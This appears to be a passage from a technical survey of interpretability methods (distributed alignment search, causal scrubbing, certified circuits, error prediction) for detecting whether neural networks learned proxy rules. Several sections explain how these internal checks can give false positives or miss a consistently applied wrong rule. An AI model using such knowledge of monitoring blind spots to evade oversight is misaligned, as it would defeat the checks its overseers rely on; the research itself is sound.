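In an algorithm that stores the two inputs separately, copying x₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) changes the answer to yes. But copying the neuron h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays no, because each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. The formulas for h₁ and h₂ rotate the point (x₁, x₂) by 20°, so rotating the activations back by 20° separates the inputs. Copying x₁ in the rotated-back activations and then reapplying the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer changes to yes.

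Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. For a vector of activations h and a rotation matrix W, it performs three steps:

1. Compute z = Wh for the base and for the source.
2. Replace k entries of the base's z with those of the source, which gives z′.
3. Continue the network's run from h′ = W⁻¹z′.

Gradient descent adjusts W, but not the network's weights, so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis. The researcher has to choose k, the number of entries that hold the variable, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k along with W.

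Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compute whether (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when both pairs contain equal objects or neither does. DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that first computes w = x and y = z. They also fine-tuned a language model to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The IIA was again 100%, for a variable recording whether one of the differing words entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

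Closer analysis found that the swapped activations in the equality network held the relation itself, while those in the language model held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could still compute the relation. The scores didn't reflect this difference, so a perfect IIA doesn't show that a network has computed a variable by that point. The network may only have the information needed to compute it, and a network with the information needed for R might use it to compute something else on unfamiliar strings.

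### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a related test called causal scrubbing in 2022. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right and checks that the network still performs well, whereas an interchange intervention usually checks for a particular change in the output.

The explanation has to state what each component computes and which features of the input matter to it. The experimenter replaces each component's activation with its activation on another random input that has the same values of those features. Components that the explanation treats as irrelevant receive activations from any input at all. The procedure works backwards from the output, making separate replacements along each path through the network. A common score is the share of the loss recovered:

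(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L is the average error on the task (the loss) and L_random is the loss when the answers have no connection to the inputs. A score of 1 means that the replacements did no harm.

Redwood's researchers applied the method to a small transformer trained to recognise balanced parentheses. They proposed that it checks both E and R, with particular attention heads responsible for each check. Scrubbing preserved much of the model's performance but not all of it, so the explanation was incomplete. When they described more accurately what an early attention head passes on, scrubbing preserved more of the performance. These scores applied only to the strings in the test set.

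That restriction matters a great deal for proxies. Suppose a network computes f, but someone proposes that its answer depends only on E. The crudest scrub replaces each string with a random familiar string that has the same E. Since E determines the right answer on familiar strings, the network's performance doesn't change, and the false explanation gets a perfect score.

A more detailed version of the same explanation would fail because it would have to treat the components that hold R as irrelevant. Scrubbing would then sometimes give "()" an R of 0, and the network would wrongly answer no. Causal scrubbing can separate f from h on familiar inputs only if the explanation specifies components and the network stores E and R in separate components.

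### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Passing such a test would be more convincing if only one explanation could pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one could, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

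They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits the neuron's inputs and outputs. This could be done in 535.8 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to groups of neurons with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

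As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match when the search started with algorithms, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers but didn't solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

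These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas, out of 56 candidates, that fitted perfectly. Two of them are

not (A and B), and (A or B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Two of the four formulas are the same calculation with 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps, and they use the same neurons. The other two compute XOR and then combine the result with "A or B" again, which doesn't change it. All four place "A and B", or its negation, in the same neuron.

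Some circuit interpretations differ more substantially. For example, a researcher can interpret one neuron in this network as computing "not both" or "neither", depending on where they draw the line between low and high activation.

Each of these explanations gives the right answer for all four possible inputs, so none of them describes a proxy. Several algorithms for f can fit a network without interfering with proxy detection. The problem arises when an algorithm for h also fits.

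This can happen if one input is missing. Without the input (1, 1), XOR and OR always give the same answer, so OR is a proxy for XOR. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "A and B" and answers yes if only the first is true. On the three familiar inputs, "A and B" is always 0, so copying its value from one input to another changes nothing. This algorithm and the proxy OR therefore predict the same output for every swap. In the parenthesis example, R varied between 0 and 1 on familiar strings, which made the informative swap possible.

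Copying A itself from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) would distinguish XOR from OR, but only because it is the same as running the network on the missing input, (1, 1).

### Any network can fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but the general theory allows any reversible alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. A suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm, provided that:

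- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer, with no ties;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer;
- the network solves the task, so its answers match the algorithm's on all the inputs considered.

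Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for language models. They prove that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second condition, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The third can fail in some models with very large vocabularies.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. There are countably many inputs, each with its own activations, but a continuum of possible activations, so almost all of the activation space is unused. The map gives each input new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the input. A look-up table can then convert one coordinate into the value of any variable in the algorithm.

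A swap replaces one coordinate of the base with that of the source. The result is normally a combination that no ordinary run produces. This combination still identifies both inputs, because the spare coordinate comes from the base, and the two inputs determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap. By the third condition, uncountably many activations make the network give that answer. The inverse map sends the combination to one of these activations that isn't already in use. An unused one always exists because there are only countably many combinations.

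In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers. For example, a network might only check whether a string has equally many opening and closing parentheses. When the experimenter copies "R" from "))(" into a run on "()", the map can set the network's activations to values that make it answer no, so the network appears to use R even though only the map does.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on real models. The models' task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were in the kitchen, and Ben gave a cup to", where the answer is Anna. The algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a multi-layer neural network as the alignment map, the IIA reached 100% even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. It was also high for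 two trained models that had not learned it.

This goes beyond the theorem, which requires the network to solve the task. IIA measures only the answers after a swap, and the map can supply those answers even if the network never gives them in an ordinary run. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control. If the untrained copy also scores 100%, the trained network's score is no evidence of what training produced.

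A network that is always right on familiar inputs matches both the algorithm for f and the algorithm for h on those inputs, so all five conditions can hold for each. When they do, the theorem gives one map under which f gets a perfect score and another under which h does. A test confined to familiar inputs can therefore separate the two rules only if something limits the choice of map.

### Allowing only linear maps

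The obvious remedy is to go back to rotations or other linear maps, which can't store a large table. Sutter and colleagues' own results partly support this. Throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a flexible eight-layer map scored almost 100%, while a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so it may also have supplied some of the answers.

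Considering only linear maps can also miss real variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in an "onion" arrangement, which no linear map can separate. It adds that nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues, however, consider several kinds of information non-linear, including days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, and numbers, which form a helix. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the circle lies within a two-dimensional linear subspace that a linear map can pick out.

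Linear maps can produce false positives too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also has an added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no effect on anything. An alignment map can then combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb.

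Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the verb direction is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones. Both "man" and "woman" are singular:

man = (−1, −0.5), woman = (1, −0.5)

The map treats the diagonal between the two directions as a single variable. Copying that variable from "woman" into a run on "man" adds 1 to both numbers and gives (0, 0.5). This changes the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model used the subject's gender to choose it.

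*Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature. Such a feature requires only a direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. DAS also found parasite features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more general than rotations. The paper concludes that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

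A network that has learned a proxy may well meet both requirements, because it can carry information about R without using it and must have some direction that changes its answer from yes to no. A map that combines the two could make the network appear to compute f. In the constructed example, copying the gender neuron alone would show that the network doesn't compute f, since the verb wouldn't change. Real networks rarely have completely inactive directions, so this check is less decisive for them.

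### Simpler maps, new names and further criteria

Another reply is to allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. In the Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, while the eight-layer map had one throughout training. The complexity a map needs is therefore informative about the network, even when the best possible score isn't. But there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same argument about probes.

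Testing the map on new kinds of input is more promising. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low on sentences with names that weren't in the map's training data, as expected if the maps had memorised facts about particular names. This test can rule out a memorised explanation, but it can't by itself distinguish f from h. If both rules predict the same results for all the test inputs, a map could work on every new name and still be compatible with both.

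Méloux and colleagues consider additional criteria, such as preferring the smallest circuit. But they doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation, and in their experiments they couldn't narrow the candidates to one by size. Another criterion is to require a causal reason for leaving out each component, and to check that the omitted parts don't affect the output. They also recommend testing an explanation in several independent ways. For a network suspected of ignoring R, for example, the evidence for f would be stronger if interchange interventions, ablations and behaviour on new kinds of string all pointed to the same components.

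### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

A circuit may also depend on the examples that a researcher happened to use. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a circuit-finding method 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the examples. Their main experiments on images drop each example with probability p = 0.6 and keep only components that the method selects more than 95% of the time. With a threshold τ for this share, the choice of components provably stays the same after any

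r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, removals or replacements of examples, with 99.9% confidence. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Other settings with larger sets of examples allowed up to 59 changes.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary circuits and scored higher. For the image classifier ResNet-101, they kept about 34% of the components and were 95% accurate on familiar images, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and were 83% accurate. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94%, compared with 7% for the full network.

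This last comparison counts against the circuits as explanations of the network, because a circuit that is right on photographs the network gets wrong doesn't describe what the network does with them. The scoring also favours such circuits because it tests each one only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

The components that the method leaves out can be the ones that reveal a proxy. In the circuit for digital watches, many of the unstable neurons responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard their removal as an improvement, and it is if the goal is a clean detector of watches, but it discards important evidence about whether the network relies on wrists to recognise watches. But if every training photograph showed a wrist, the wrist neurons would probably be stable and receive a certificate. The guarantee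 covers small changes to the examples, not the disagreement set.

According to Anani and colleagues, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use formal verification to prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful to the network under small changes to the input. The method currently works only for small networks, and small changes to a familiar input may not produce any input on which f and h differ.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

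In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without having to choose a candidate algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network.

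Each round makes this comparison once for each network and counts how often the network's own variant is closer. If s is the total after n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks use the same algorithm, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

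Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sort the list, and two count to detect duplicates. Each algorithm had 100 variants. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families of language models tested, and 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit studies had found the same division.

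For proxies, this suggests training one reference network known to compute f and another known to compute h, then measuring which of them the network being tested resembles more. Sun and Toneva's permutation experiment doesn't test that use, because all six algorithms compute the same function. A low score against the reference for f could also mean that the network computes f in another way. The method also requires identifying irrelevant components before making variants, so any mistake in the circuit affects the variants too. A component that has no effect on familiar inputs may matter on D.

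### Prediction instead of uniqueness

Researchers can also stop looking for a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. They cite a dispute over DAS. Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still allow people to predict and control the network.

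That standard suits the study of proxies if the predictions cover inputs on which the proxy and the intended computation give different answers. All the explanations of the XOR network predict the same answers, so there is no need to choose among them. But the explanations based on f and h make opposite predictions about ")(", so running the network on that string tests them directly. A researcher who can't construct such an input needs other predictions that could turn out wrong, such as whether an ablation has the same effect on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, or how low the network's accuracy could be.

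## Can a network's internals predict how it will treat unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers can also test an explanation of a network by using it to predict the unchanged network's answers on new inputs. For a suspected proxy, a prediction is useful if it covers the disagreement set D and the person making it has studied the network only on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network would follow on D. Huang, Tao and colleagues predicted which individual answers would be wrong in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025).

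### 270 networks and two rules

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses. For a string of n symbols, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols. In this notation, the two rules that fit all the training data are:

- Counting: answer yes if o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: answer yes if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

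The rules disagree about the string "())(()":

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

There are three of each symbol, so the counting rule gives yes. At position 3 the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones, so the nesting rule gives no.

Half of the 200,000 training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal counts. A separate test used 1,000 strings that had equal counts but were not properly nested, so all of them were in D. A network that checks nesting gets 100% on this test, and one that only compares counts gets 0%.

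The 270 networks had one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in random seed and in weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On D, 66 networks scored 0% and 28 scored 90% or more, but only three of those scored 100%. Another 18 followed a third rule that nobody had designed into the data.

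Li and colleagues say that rule-following is categorical, because networks with similar answers form distinct clusters. The counts only partly support this, since the remaining 158 networks, more than half, scored above 0% and below 90%. Some were close to one end of that range, but many must have used one rule for some strings in D and the other rule for the rest.

### What determined the rule

Depth mattered most. No one-layer network learned nesting, and 61 of the 90 were perfect counters. Two-layer networks tended most towards nesting, and only 2% of them scored below 20% on D. Three-layer networks varied widely, with 20 scoring below 10% and 13 scoring at least 90%. The number of attention heads per layer had no significant effect.

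Weight decay made the networks more consistent, but it increased the preference for nesting in two-layer networks and for counting in the others. This complicates the idea that training favours the simplest rule. Both rules fit the familiar strings perfectly, so the theory of Marty and colleagues predicts that a network will learn whichever has the shorter description. These results suggest that the rule with the shorter description may differ between two-layer and three-layer networks.

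Changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the training data, could also change a network's accuracy on D by more than 90 percentage points. The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time. Every LSTM scored above 60% on D, so none had learned to count.

### A dormant rule

The 18 networks with the third rule all had one layer and no weight decay. On D, they output yes if the string began with "(" and no if it began with ")". They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts about half of the strings with unequal counts and so would be right only about 75% of the time.

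On D the rule scores about 55%, and a short calculation explains why. Take a random arrangement of ten opening and ten closing parentheses. It starts with ")" half the time, and it is properly nested with probability 1/11. Every nested string starts with "(", so among the strings that are not nested, the share that starts with ")" is

½ ÷ (1 − 1/11) = 55%

As with Charton's GCD models, the networks' answers look regular only when the inputs are sorted by the right feature. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the networks were guessing.

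Most one-layer networks seem to have treated D this way for a time early in training. Li and colleagues suggest that a circuit for the first-symbol rule forms early and that the network later learns to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. Weight decay tends to remove unneeded circuits, which would explain why no network trained with it kept the rule. Li and colleagues did not isolate the circuit, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a researcher could find a circuit that counts accurately on familiar strings and still wrongly predict how the network will treat D.

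### Attention heads that track violations

Each network outputs its answer at a marker after the string. The researchers measured each head's attention from that marker to every position in the string. They call position j a violation if o(j) < c(j), as at position 3 in the example. A head tracks violations on a string if every violation gets more attention than every non-violation, or if every violation gets less. They call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

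A researcher can find these heads using only familiar strings, because many strings with unequal counts also contain violations. There are two main types:

- Violation-detecting heads always favour the violations.
- Sign-matching heads favour the violations if the last position is one, and the other positions if it isn't.

Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both. No network had a hierarchical head in its first layer, which is consistent with one-layer networks failing to learn nesting.

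The simplest forecast is that a network with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested it on the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as following the rule if it scored above 50% on D. The forecast had a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the networks with such a head followed the rule. Its recall was 68%, so 32% of the networks that followed the rule had no such head. Earlier research had shown that a transformer can check nesting without one, by paying equal attention to every position.

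High precision is easier to achieve when most networks follow the nesting rule anyway, as two-layer networks tended to. A better measure is the AUC-ROC, the probability that a forecast gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one:

AUC-ROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

Here S₊ and S₋ are the two scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers fitted three kinds of forecast to some of the 270 networks and tested them on the rest, first splitting the networks at random, then holding out all those with one combination of depth and weight decay.

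| Basis of the forecast | Random split | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks were available for comparison, the training settings predicted the rule better than the internals did, partly because the random split included one-layer networks, none of which learned nesting. The internals predicted it better only for a new combination of settings, where predictions from the settings were barely better than guessing.

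The statistics in the second row, which include the largest attention weight and the average position that a head attends to, require no knowledge of violations. They worked slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so interpreting the heads made the forecast easier to understand but not more accurate.

### Removing the heads

If these networks check nesting by tracking violations, disabling that tracking should reduce their accuracy on D. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on D fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads were just as strongly associated with nesting, yet they interfered with it. Disabling one head at a time gave the same pattern, as did replacing each head's attention with its average.

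This reversal applies to heads that the researchers classified by their behaviour on D. Heads can change type between familiar strings and D, and 25% of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on D. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on D, so the heads behind the forecast from familiar data generally supported nesting. Prediction and cause differ most clearly for heads classified on D, whose presence predicted nesting with 94% precision and 53% recall.

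The researchers suggest that the harmful heads may be a side effect of learning to check nesting, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The heads are unlikely to be leftovers from early training, because weight decay made them more common.

The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%. Across the networks, its effects on familiar strings and on D had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the lost attention on familiar strings but are less reliable on D. So if ablating a component changes nothing on familiar inputs, that is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter on unfamiliar ones.

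### Turning statements into questions

The second population was 79 language models with about 19 million parameters each. They learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In every training sentence, these were the same word.

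In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the main auxiliary to the front gives the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split into two groups on unfamiliar ones. They had the same design and training settings, so the differences came essentially from their random seeds.

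Of the 79 models in this population, 59 had a head that paid more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. The presence of such a head predicted correct treatment of unfamiliar sentences with 76% precision and 85% recall. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the correct rule, so predicting the correct rule for every model would have a precision of 67%. About eight of the 20 models without such a head followed the correct rule. The AUC-ROC was 0.76.

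The design of the data may explain why this prediction was weaker. In familiar sentences, the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would also appear to track the main one. This confusion is less likely with violations in a string of parentheses, because a head that tracks them has to respond to the order of the symbols.

Disabling the heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar ones perfect. So although the heads were associated with the correct rule, they did not visibly support or suppress it.

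### Checking whether a mechanism still works

A forecast about a whole network doesn't show which of its answers to trust. Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether each answer from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B would be correct. They checked whether the model, on a new prompt, still carried out the relevant step of an algorithm that earlier research had proposed for the task.

One of their tasks is the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used. For "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a pen to", the proposed algorithm stores the position of the answer, "first", and then looks up the name in that position. Counterfactual simulation checks this step as follows:

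1. Find the activations that hold the position, using distributed alignment search on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and save those activations.
3. Copy them into runs on k familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Measure how often the answers change as the algorithm predicts.

For example, copying "first" into a run on "Carl and Dora were working at the shop. Carl decided to give a book to" should change the answer from Dora to Carl. For a new prompt x, the score is

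score(x) = share of familiar prompts b for which N(b, V ← x) = A(b, v ← x)

where N is the network, A is the algorithm, and V holds the variable v. This is the interchange intervention accuracy with the same source every time. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the position properly on the new prompt, so its answer is less likely to be right.

The method has an important weakness when a model applies a proxy consistently. If the model stores "first" for every prompt, copying that value will reliably produce the first name. Huang and colleagues allow the expected value to come from either the new prompt or the model's own answer. Using the answer gives the consistent proxy a perfect score, while using the prompt requires the experimenter to already know the right answer. The method is therefore better suited to failures in which a good mechanism breaks down than to those in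 which the model reliably computes the wrong thing.

Value probing is an alternative that takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier on the same activations to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", using only familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. A new prompt's score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If the activations lie near the boundary between two values, the score is low and the method predicts that the model will answer incorrectly.

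### How well the checks predicted errors

The comparison included two established approaches. One measures confidence by the model's output token probabilities. The other trains a probe on examples of right and wrong answers, usually using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The researchers then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol in a question about prices. The meaning of "unfamiliar" is looser here than in the parentheses experiments, because outsiders don't know all of Llama's training data. The changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. The table gives the AUC-ROC for seven of the ten changes.

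| Task | Change | Best established method | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a price is within a range | New currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Name the person who receives an object | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Name a city's country | Labels in another language | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Name a city's country | Examples only from Suriname | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Extra option falsely stating that A is correct | 0.770 | 0.810 |
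| Obey an instruction not to identify Harry Potter passages | Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.860 |
| Obey an instruction not to identify Harry Potter passages | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation worked best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% in AUC-ROC over earlier methods. The gain over the best established method for each change is smaller, averaging about 0.08 across the seven changes in the table. But that comparison favours the established methods, since nobody knows beforehand which one will work best. Value probing was competitive on only a few changes.

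Good results on familiar prompts can be misleading, as they were for the ordinary probes. On the price task, the probe at the last token had an AUC-ROC of 0.955 for familiar prompts and 0.627 after the change of currency. On the name task, a change of wording lowered the AUC-ROC from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

Confidence also became less informative as the task got harder. In another test, the researchers gave the model two example cities from one country, then asked about a city elsewhere. The model was right 89% of the time when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. The AUC-ROC of one confidence measure fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

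A detector with a good AUC-ROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones, which is consistent with an AUC-ROC of about 0.88. If the model is 96% accurate, 1,000 answers include 40 errors. The detector catches 32 of them but also flags 192 right answers, so only one flagged answer in seven is wrong.

The method also needs a known algorithm for the task. For the exam questions, Huang and colleagues had only a mechanism for choosing among lettered options, with nothing specific to algebra or law. On the familiar versions of these questions, the method did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 against 0.810).

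### Simplified models that fail on unfamiliar inputs

An earlier study, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024), gave reasons to doubt such forecasts. It tested a common way of understanding attention heads. Where a head attends depends on how a vector for the current token, the query, compares with a vector for each available token, the key. Researchers often reduce these vectors to a few dimensions or group them into clusters before interpreting them. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified vectors back into the network and checked whether its predictions stayed the same.

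"Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models" describes two-layer transformers trained to predict closing brackets in text with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. A simplified version that kept only four dimensions in the second layer preserved nearly all of the network's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have concluded that the network had learned a cruder rule than it had.

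Another simplification gave the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to the token with the highest attention score. The simplified version matched the original network well, except on text nested more than ten levels deep, where it was slightly more accurate, so a forecast based on it would have been too optimistic.

The first mismatch seems to occur because simplifying the vectors removes details that rarely matter in training. The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for unfamiliar text. Using unfamiliar examples to choose the dimensions might help, but not if the network represents an important feature only weakly, because these methods keep the features that vary most.

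Larger transformers that had learned to complete Java code showed a similar gap. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that required copying a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one copying head preserved 75% of these predictions in Java but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

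*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task may explain the model's behaviour poorly on another. When the data mixed two tasks with different mechanisms, existing methods returned a single combined circuit that seemed about as faithful as separate ones. A circuit can therefore score well for faithfulness on familiar data without revealing that the model uses several mechanisms.

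These results are consistent with the forecasts from hierarchical heads. Friedman and colleagues replaced the network with a simplified description, so any missing detail could cause a wrong prediction. Li and colleagues needed only one feature that distinguished two kinds of network, and they checked it against networks whose behaviour on D they had measured.

### Tests on larger models

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) extends these questions to harder tasks through a competition on olympiad mathematics. Participants receive a problem that a model solves correctly and must predict from its internals whether the model will also solve altered versions. For example, the organisers can change the side lengths of a triangle in a geometry problem and calculate the new answer with a short program.

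Two simple methods were tested on an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a balanced sample on which guessing would be right half the time. A probe at the last token of the problem was 58.4% accurate (±7.5 points), which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning was 69.2% accurate (±10.1 points). Both figures may be somewhat too high, because they are the best results among several types of classifier, and the probe also used the best layer.

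The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page describes a setup in which each problem comes with one of two models, one that passed every robustness check and one that failed at least one. An entry could then do well by recognising which model it had received, which would be a proxy for the competition's intended task. Štefánik and colleagues describe a safer design, with at least eight models and a separate label for each combination of model, problem and type of change. The page lists the results workshop for 11 December 2026.

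*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to choose an image classifier before release and to monitor it afterwards. The monitoring score compares the strengths of a network's internal connections on familiar images with those on new ones. A large difference suggests that accuracy may have fallen, and calculating it doesn't require the right answers. The paper reports that its measures' correlations with accuracy were higher than those of existing measures, by an average of 34.1% for monitoring and 13.4% for choosing a model.

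*Inside-Out* reports results for twelve pairs of image styles, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. Averaged over these pairs, one version of the circuit score explained 86% of the variance in accuracy on the new style, while accuracy on familiar images explained 77%. But the two ranked the models almost equally well, with average rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.88, so the circuit score would add little for someone who only wants to pick the best model on these images.

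### Does a forecast need a causally correct explanation?

Huang and colleagues argue that a network's internals can predict how it will treat unfamiliar inputs, but that only the features it uses to produce its answers do so reliably. They found that many features predicted errors on familiar prompts, but the few that still did after the prompts changed were mostly ones with a causal effect on the answer. Features with a stronger causal effect were also generally better at predicting errors.

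However, some activations in early layers predicted errors poorly even though interchange interventions showed that they had a causal effect. The researchers suggest that the model easily computes the quantities these activations represent whether or not it goes on to give the right answer, so a correct explanation of an early step can't reveal a failure in a later one.

Li and colleagues take the opposite view, that an explanation is useful if it predicts behaviour, even if the structure it describes doesn't produce that behaviour. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance through correlations alone. The sign-matching heads and the heads in the question-forming models support their view.

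The two answers are compatible because they concern different forecasts. Li and colleagues predict how new networks will behave, and a side effect of learning the nesting rule can be a good sign of their behaviour if the new networks were trained similarly. Huang and colleagues predict how one network will behave on new prompts. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers can stop doing so when the prompts change, as happened with the ordinary probes. The correlation across networks also weakened under new training settings, where the AUC-ROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

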